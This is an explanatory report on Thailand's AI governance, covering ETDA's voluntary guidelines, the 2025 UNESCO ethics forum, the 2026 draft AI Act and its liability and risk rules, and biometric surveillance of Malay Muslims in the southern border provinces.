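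The most useful part of the guideline for a manager is probably its list of eight limits, each with an example. In one, a chatbot recommends shares in a company that doesn't exist. In another, a teacher has AI mark essays and then cannot explain the scores. In a third, a patient with stomach pain is advised to take an antacid when the real problem is the pancreas. AIGC takes its list of risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These range from false but convincing answers to assistance with making weapons. The guideline defines generative AI as technology that makes content in response to a person's prompt. This definition fits agents poorly, because an agent can also send messages, change files or buy things.

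ETDA offers three tools with the guidance: a readiness assessment, a one-page form for describing a planned use of AI, and a risk assessment. In 2026 it added a Thai playbook based on UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, according to RYT9 (July 2026). Organisations following the playbook identify who a system affects, plan safeguards before using it, name someone responsible and keep checking the system afterwards. Organisations assess themselves in all of these. ETDA plans up to 50 guidelines and tools, according to an article on Magzter.

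### Uptake, and the attempt to bind state agencies

There is little evidence of how many organisations follow the guidance. A 2024 survey that ETDA helped run, reported in Bangkok Post's *Survey says strong appetite to adopt AI among Thai firms*, measured how many organisations use AI, not how well they govern it. In Khaosod English's *Thailand’s First AI Readiness Index* (2026), a sponsored article, the head of the state's science and innovation policy office called data on organisations' readiness "fragmented". The centre's training sessions show interest, but a session for a bank does not mean the bank set up a council.

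Making the standards compulsory would change this for the public sector, but the government is well behind schedule. Bangkok Post reported that all government agencies would have to follow them from 2025. On 30 June 2026, a committee under the digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, was still considering the guideline for executives. Despite its title, Thairath's *DE Board Approves Stronger AI Governance* (2026) reports only that the committee agreed to send the guideline to the national digital economy board for endorsement, after which it would go to the cabinet.

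Accounts also differ on what approval would do. GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* says the guideline would become mandatory for every state agency that uses AI. Thairath says only that agencies would be informed of it and could put it into practice. Neither mentions a penalty or an inspector, and without either, an agency could comply by setting up a council that rarely meets.

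More than 90% of Thai students and 81% of teachers use AI, but schools lack training and ethical rules for it, according to The Nation's *Thailand Leads ASEAN in AI Adoption* (2026). In July 2026 ETDA gathered more than 100 school heads, teachers, parents and others to help design a governance framework for education. ETDA's partners include UNICEF Thailand, the office that runs state basic education and Silpakorn University, according to Bangkokbiznews. The framework is to cover how schools choose, develop and use AI, including privacy, fairness and children's rights. A draft guide for the general public warns people not to type personal, financial or secret government information into public AI tools, according to Digital Watch's *New public guidance launched to promote responsible AI use in Thailand*.

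### The 2025 UNESCO forum in Bangkok

From 24 to 27 June 2025, Thailand hosted the third UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, the first held in the Asia-Pacific region. More than 1,200 people from 88 countries attended, including over 35 ministers, according to ASPBAE, a regional adult education association that took part. ETDA's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025) gives the number of countries as 104.

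UNESCO launched two networks at the forum. The Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities lets regulators share knowledge and help each other apply AI policy. Luxembourg's data protection authority, CNPD (2025), sent an official to a closed session on 24 June, where members discussed the network's aims and the benefits of joining. The other network brings together civil society groups and universities. Globethics, an ethics organisation that supports this second network, hopes it will give its members a say in international AI standards.

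Neither network can give orders to a government or a company, and the 2021 recommendation behind the forum is not binding either. Two side events ended with a joint statement, BRIDGES's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*, which calls for governing AI as a public good, giving communities a say over their data and limiting AI's environmental impact. The organisers committed only to further work, such as suggesting improvements to UNESCO's readiness assessment.

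In her speech, Prime Minister Paetongtarn said Thailand had committed over US$15.4 billion to infrastructure, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025). A month earlier, her digital minister had only expected that same 500 billion baht from investors. ETDA's account of the speech also gives a goal of at least 4 billion baht in economic value from AI projects by 2027. The 2022 plan had aimed for 48 billion baht from prototypes and socially useful businesses alone, so either the government had cut its target sharply or the two figures count different things. Paetongtarn also said Thailand was developing a tool to track how UNESCO's members carry out the recommendation.

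OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek did not attend the forum, and neither did government delegations from the United States and China, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025). The companies' absence matters because they build many of the models that the forum was discussing. Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce did attend, according to The Thaiger's *UNESCO*. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the forum that countries easily agree on words such as transparency but find it much harder to turn them into measures. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa said many civil society groups had lost funding after the US closed its aid agency. UNESCO's Irakli Khodeli insisted the event was "not a talk shop". UNESCO paid for the reporter's trip, though the article is not flattering.

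### The AI Governance Practice Center

The forum's main result for Thailand was the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC). Digital minister Prasert Jantararuangtong proposed it on 24 June, according to The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025), and Paetongtarn announced it the next day. ETDA promised that the centre would be a regional hub for training, certification and research. It also said Paetongtarn and UNESCO's director-general had agreed to make the centre a UNESCO "Regional Partner" for carrying out the recommendation.

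That title is weaker than the status ETDA wants, which is that of a Category 2 centre. A member state runs and pays for such a centre under a formal agreement with UNESCO, but the centre is not part of UNESCO. The application process includes feasibility studies and an evaluation by UNESCO, and should last until early 2028, according to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026).

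The new centre is mostly the old one with a wider role. A year after the launch, ETDA was still saying that AIGC was "set to become" AIGPC, and the change had not happened by August 2026, according to the news site Spring News (2026). By November, Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) treated AIGPC as an existing body with four tasks: writing guidelines and tools, monitoring AI risks and laws, training staff and advising organisations. These tasks do not include certification, and AIGC already did most of them.

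The centre's most visible work in 2026 was AI Governance Week, from 29 June to 3 July. According to ETDA's press release, carried by RYT9, the event had more than 1,000 people on site, 24,000 online and 77 speakers. Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Meta ran workshops on using AI safely. Other sessions covered red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Red teaming seems more valuable than another set of principles, particularly for banks, which already use AI to verify customers and spot unusual transactions. The Thailand AI Red Teaming Challenge is meant to make such testing routine.

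### Thailand in ASEAN and beyond

Thailand's preference for guidance fits the approach of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which published a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024. OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* describes the guide as voluntary and adaptable to each country's readiness. A supplement, ASEAN (2025), recommends policies for generative AI, including ways to trace where content came from. Thairath reported that ASEAN's members have also approved a joint course on responsible AI. ETDA argues that the region needs a place to compare methods rather than identical laws, and it wants Thailand to be that place.

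Singapore also relies on voluntary frameworks, and its 2019 model framework used the same three levels of human control that ETDA adopted four years later. Vietnam instead passed an AI law in December 2025. Thailand's 2026 draft Act would bring Thailand closer to Vietnam's approach.

A binding regional agreement may come from trade policy. Thailand chaired the negotiations for the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which members substantially concluded in October 2025. The agreement mainly covers digital trade, payments and data flows, and includes AI as a subject for cooperation.

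Outside the region, Thailand has been a candidate for OECD membership since 2024, so the OECD will compare its policies with OECD standards, including those on AI. It also belongs to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the G7's voluntary principles for advanced AI. Thailand did not sign the non-binding Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, but in 2025 it joined the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which is also non-binding.

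In Geneva on 7 July 2026, Chaichanok offered Thailand as an "AI Governance Sandbox" where governments, companies and researchers could test rules together, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Thailand's statement at the High-level Governmental Plenary* (2026). Post Today reported that ETDA's own governance sandbox was still only a plan in November, so Thailand made the offer before it had a working sandbox to show visitors.

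At the 2025 forum, the digital ministry's top civil servant said that Thailand would not take sides between the United States and China and would develop its own AI ecosystem. Huawei's place beside three American companies at AI Governance Week was consistent with that. Bangkokbiznews reported on 2 November 2026 that the ministry had since held talks with the White House science office about AI in government. The Americans presented SI Spark, a programme backed by the US government, and the two sides discussed placing American advisers in Thai agencies to assess the agencies' needs and recommend suitable advanced AI. Bangkokbiznews reported no signed agreement, and less than three weeks later the US began requiring licences for the chips that Thai data centres want to buy.

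## The draft AI law and biometric surveillance in the southern provinces

ETDA's guidance carries no penalties, and officials have been trying to write a binding law since 2022. They have produced three drafts and one outline, none of which has come into force. On 18 November 2026, Post Today reported that ETDA was still pushing for the latest version.

### The drafts before 2026

In 2022, ONDE, the digital economy commission's office, drafted a royal decree on businesses that use AI, intended to control risky systems. The government can issue a royal decree under an existing act without a vote in parliament. ETDA, which is linked to the same ministry as ONDE, separately drafted an act to promote AI innovation and help developers, with a sandbox for testing products and arrangements for sharing data.

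The work then paused for two years. At a public session on 2 May 2025, ETDA explained that the earlier drafts followed the EU's legal framework and that changes in Thai law and technology now called for a revision, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). The EU did not finish its AI Act until 2024, so the Thai drafters had been following a law that was still changing. Thailand also held an election and changed governments in 2023, which probably added to the delay.

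The 2025 principles brought the two efforts together. They still sorted AI by risk, but sector regulators would decide which systems to ban or treat as high-risk, according to MLex's *Thailand opens public consultation on revised AI regulatory framework* (2025). For example, the central bank could have judged credit scoring, and the health authorities could have judged diagnostic software. Wisit Wisitsora-at, the digital ministry's top civil servant, said that the aim was to put all developers and service providers under the same rules and that the principles were not meant to hamper investment, Leesa-nguansuk and Tortermvasana reported in *New AI law wins government support* (2025).

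ETDA intended to take the draft to the cabinet by the end of July 2025, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*. But the Constitutional Court suspended Prime Minister Paetongtarn at the start of July and removed her in August, and her successor dissolved parliament in December. ETDA took its next public step in July 2026, when it published the full draft.

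### What the 2026 draft Act would require

Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates the draft's release to 2 July, while Baker McKenzie (2026) and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) date it to 9 July. The consultation opened on 9 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and closed on 14 August.

The draft covers AI that affects people in Thailand, wherever the provider is based. A foreign provider with Thai users must appoint a local coordinator or representative. For some types of system, that representative may need full authority to act for the provider, with no limit on liability. The draft exempts personal and household use, university research that an ethics committee has approved, and development work before a product's release. A royal decree can add exemptions.

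The draft law bans outright any AI that manipulates people with subliminal techniques or causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. A national AI committee can ban other kinds of AI.

High-risk systems are those that a royal decree designates because they affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. The list omits hiring, lending and education, though the EU's AI Act treats many systems in those areas as high-risk. A Thai bank that uses software to reject loan applicants might therefore avoid the strictest duties. Another decree could require companies to notify the regulator, register or obtain a licence before deploying certain systems.

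Tilleke & Gibbins describe these main duties:

| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Make it fit for its purpose, transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human control |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Manage risks, follow the provider's instructions, assign capable people to oversee it, keep logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks |
| Developer of an image, audio or video generator | Assess and reduce risks, and embed a mark that software can read |
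| Person who publishes AI content on a listed subject | Disclose that AI made or altered it |
| Platform | Assess risks, check AI content, display labels, let users report problems and prepare an annual summary |

The listed subjects are national security, elections, the credibility of investments, the properties of food or drugs, impersonation and illegal acts. For high-risk systems, the regulator may also issue guidelines in 13 areas, such as bias, cybersecurity and complaints.

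Two powers matter particularly to companies that sell to the state. The committee could set compulsory contract terms for AI services to government agencies and critical infrastructure, including what happens to data when a contract ends. It could also require companies to process data in Thailand for services of national importance. The TH-AI Passport contract already has a similar rule, but a general requirement could force some foreign cloud services to rent or build capacity in the country.

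The draft keeps much of ETDA's earlier interest in promoting AI. It provides for a sandbox in regulated sectors and for sharing data through the state's Big Data Institute. Companies that follow approved good practice could also have an advantage when applying for investment incentives.

Fines would run from 1 million to 5 million baht (roughly US$30,000 to US$150,000). The regulator could order a company to correct inadequate safeguards. With the minister's approval, it could also ask a court to suspend a service or order a recall and, if the provider still did not comply, to make internet companies block the system in Thailand. The measures on launching AI products would apply when the Act is published, and those on risk control and serious incidents 180 days later.

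### How the rules would apply to a fake election video

A campaign volunteer uses an American company's image generator to make a video of a rival candidate taking an envelope of cash. He posts it on social media a week before the vote.

The draft applies to the company, even though it has no office in Thailand, because the video affects people there. The company needs a local representative, and its software must put a machine-readable mark in the file. The volunteer must disclose that AI made the video, because elections are on the list and a campaign post would hardly count as personal or household use. The platform must label the video and give the rival's team a way to report it.

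This works as long as the mark survives. Some marks disappear when someone records the screen or compresses the video, and a volunteer who downloads an open model can often switch off the marking. The platform then has to recognise the video on its own, because a volunteer who wants to deceive voters is unlikely to disclose that it is AI-generated.

A label also leaves the video online. The court procedures are mainly for stopping a service and could easily take longer than the remaining week. Thai election law already forbids smearing a candidate with falsehoods, so the election commission may be able to act faster under that law.

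The rival might then sue for damages. The draft imposes joint liability regardless of intent or negligence. The only defences are force majeure, the victim's own conduct and compliance with an official order, so misuse by a customer is not a defence. On a literal reading, the American company could owe damages for a video it had marked correctly, although a court might decide that the volunteer, rather than the software, caused the harm.

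### Objections to the draft

A good argument for liability without fault is that a person harmed by an AI system usually cannot inspect it, so proving negligence may be impossible. Thailand has applied such liability to unsafe products since 2008. But the 2008 law protects a manufacturer whose customer ignored clear instructions, and the AI draft needs a similar defence because people can misuse a general-purpose model in far more ways than a household appliance.

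The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia objects mainly to how much the draft leaves for later. The draft does not define adequate preventive measures, set out how compliance will be judged, or clearly name a single regulator. The firm expects sector regulators to write many of the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency closes consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) reports that the draft makes the existing committee behind the national AI plan the AI authority. Both could be true if the committee sets policy and sector regulators enforce it. Still, a committee of ministers, officials and outside experts is poorly suited to daily supervision.

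The government can amend a decree faster than parliament can amend an act, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But members of parliament would vote without knowing which systems are high-risk or need a licence, and a start-up could not find out by reading the Act.

The minimum fine of 1 million baht could ruin a start-up, while the maximum of 5 million is trivial for a large American developer. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Large foreign companies would probably fear being blocked more than being fined in Thailand. A sandbox helps a small firm test its product, but the firm still has to pay for lawyers, logs and risk assessments once it starts selling.

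Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of Thailand's securities commission, would start with existing laws for problems such as cloned voices in scams and discrimination in hiring. In Post Today (September 2026), he argues that Thailand needs a risk-based framework but should not rush into a strict law like the EU's. He points out that a broad definition of AI would cover harmless systems, such as those in games, while a narrow one would leave out dangerous ones. He wants the government to study the likely effects before drafting a law, and he prefers Singapore's practical guidance.

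He is persuasive about scams, because fraud is a crime whether or not the voice is real. Hiring is a harder case, because an applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and the PDPA gives her no explicit right to refuse an automated decision. A new law could fill that gap, but the draft would do so only if a decree classified hiring software as high-risk or the discrimination was broad enough to trigger the ban.

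ETDA made its case for legislation during the 2025 consultation, when its adviser Sak Segkhoonthod said Thailand needed an AI law to manage the technology's effects, according to The Thaiger. On 27 August 2026, a human rights assembly also backed taking the draft law forward as a way to assess risks and decide who is responsible, according to The Active, a news site run by Thai PBS.

### Where the draft stands

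ETDA has to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the draft. The responsible ministry then asks the cabinet to approve the draft in principle before it goes through the ordinary legislative process. Rajah & Tann Asia estimated in July 2026 that this would take six to 24 months, which means the process would end between early 2027 and mid-2028.

The early date looks unrealistic. On 20 October the cabinet reviewed 39 bills it had already approved, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026). The AI draft was not among the seven that had yet to reach parliament. It was probably not among the other 32 either, because those were already before the House or the Senate and the AI draft's consultation had closed only nine weeks earlier.

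A change to data protection law could come sooner. In July 2026 the House secretariat invited comments on a People's Party bill to bring the PDPA closer to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the news site Prachatai. The GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by machine, so the bill might give Thais some protection the PDPA lacks.

### Face scans for SIM cards

The strictest biometric measures in Thailand apply in the southern border provinces, where most people are Malay Muslims and an insurgency has caused roughly 7,000 deaths since 2004. In June 2019 the Internal Security Operations Command (ISOC), the state body that coordinates the counterinsurgency, required mobile phone users there to register their faces.

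The order covered 1.5 million phone numbers, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand orders facial biometrics collection for SIM use in Muslim-majority states*. It applied in Pattani, Yala and Narathiwat and in four districts of Songkhla: Chana, Na Thawi, Saba Yoi and Thepha. People had until 31 October to submit a photo or lose their mobile reception. Operators reportedly cut off several people who failed to register, according to *The Patani Panopticon*, an article on the Southeast Asian politics website New Mandala. Elsewhere in Thailand, an identity card or passport was enough at the time, Coda Story reported.

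Colonel Watcharakorn Onngon, a deputy spokesman for the southern army, said the army wanted to trace the owners of mobile phones that insurgents had used to set off bombs, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thailand orders phone users in Muslim-majority south to submit photos* (2019). Prayut Chan-o-cha, then prime minister, said that people in the south were not complaining because they knew the scheme reduced violence.

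The army's aim is reasonable, since a SIM card registered in a false name does not help investigators identify its user. But checking that a customer matches his identity card requires only one comparison, at the shop. Storing faces in a database also lets a computer compare a stranger on camera with everyone in it. The army's argument about bombs justifies the check much better than the database. An attacker can also avoid both by using a stolen phone or one from across the Malaysian border.

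The Cross Cultural Foundation, a Thai human rights group, warned that the scheme could violate privacy and that racial profiling could get innocent people arrested, according to The Nation's *Facial recognition push in South raises rights concern*. Prayut's claim that nobody was complaining was wrong. Coda Story interviewed a 21-year-old man from Songkhla who had refused on principle to give his fingerprints and a face scan.

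### Cameras and face recognition

More than 8,000 AI-enabled cameras in the southern border provinces feed a central surveillance system, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. Officials said the network would keep residents safe. Pornpen Khongkachonkiet, who directs the Cross Cultural Foundation, said there were few details about who supplied the technology, how the authorities used it or what protected the public.

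In November 2020 the military denied using AI to monitor Muslims, BenarNews reported in *Thai Military Denies Using AI to Monitor Muslims in Deep South*. Colonel Watcharakorn also denied that SIM registration photos were used for an AI system. Anchana Heemmina, a local rights campaigner and critic of the army, told BenarNews that she wasn't sure whether the military's cameras used AI, but she thought SIM registration would make that possible.

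An AI-enabled camera may only count cars or read number plates, so the network's existence does not contradict the denial or prove the suspicion that the authorities match faces on the street with SIM photos. An independent inspection could settle the question by checking which databases the system connects to and what searches its operators have run.

### DNA collection

Malay Muslims have complained about DNA sampling since 2012, according to the Cross Cultural Foundation's *Southern Thailand* (2020). Chanatip Tatiyakaroonwong, a researcher who studied the practice from April 2019 to April 2020, found that security forces often collected biometric data at checkpoints and during searches of homes, villages, dormitories and private religious schools. They also collected it at the homes of southerners living in Bangkok. In Global Voices' *A glimpse at Thailand's digital ID* (2020), he writes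 that the sampling began at random and became more systematic. He warns that it could amount to racial profiling because officers choose people by ethnicity rather than by objective signs of suspicion.

The disagreement is over whether people consented to giving samples, as few people dispute that the state has taken them. Context reports that the authorities deny taking any without consent. Thai criminal procedure lets investigators obtain samples in serious cases if the person consents, but consent means little when a soldier asks for it at a checkpoint. Martial law and the 2005 emergency decree have let security forces in much of the region detain people without charge, so a villager may reasonably fear refusing.

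DNA is valuable to the police because it can link a suspect to a bomb or a weapon. Sampling people who are not suspects is harder to justify. A man's sample can also be used to identify his brothers and children, who have not consented.

### Whether the PDPA or the draft Act would apply

The PDPA treats face-recognition data and genetic data as sensitive and normally requires explicit consent to collect them. Its main provisions took effect only in June 2022, well after the SIM deadline. Section 4 exempts the operations of public authorities responsible for state security or public safety, including forensic science. A mobile operator must therefore follow the PDPA when it handles a customer's photo, but ISOC can rely on the exemption once it has a copy. Exempt agencies must still keep the data secure, but the person in the photo cannot use the Act to make ISOC show or erase it.

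The People's Party bill would not necessarily change this. The GDPR does not cover national security, and the EU has a separate law for police data, so Thailand could copy the GDPR closely and still not regulate the southern databases. Other Thai laws widen the state's powers. Context cites the Computer Crime Act and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which allow surveillance and data seizure in national security cases.

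The 2026 draft Act leaves regulation of the southern cameras more open. The exemptions that Tilleke & Gibbins list do not mention the army or the police, and a decree can designate AI that affects national security as high-risk. If a decree covered the cameras, their operators would have to keep logs, assign capable staff to oversee the system and manage its risks. The government could instead exempt the cameras by decree, without asking parliament.

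The ban on broad discrimination might help a Malay Muslim who challenged the system in court. The case would probably depend on the word "irrelevant". The army could argue that ethnicity and religion are relevant in an insurgency by Malay Muslim separatists. The challenger's lawyers would answer that an officer can learn almost nothing from either about any one of more than a million residents. The draft's two named bans do not mention live face recognition in public places. The EU's AI Act prohibits most police use of it, though it too exempts military and national security systems.

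An AI law would mostly not cover DNA sampling, because collecting DNA does not involve AI. It would also not cover photos in a SIM register until software searches them. Limits on collecting such data would have to come from the PDPA, criminal procedure or the security laws.

Enforcement would also be awkward because the prime minister chairs the National AI Committee, which the draft would make the AI authority, and is by law the director of ISOC. If a Pattani resident complained about the cameras, the same person could head both the regulator and the agency named in the complaint.
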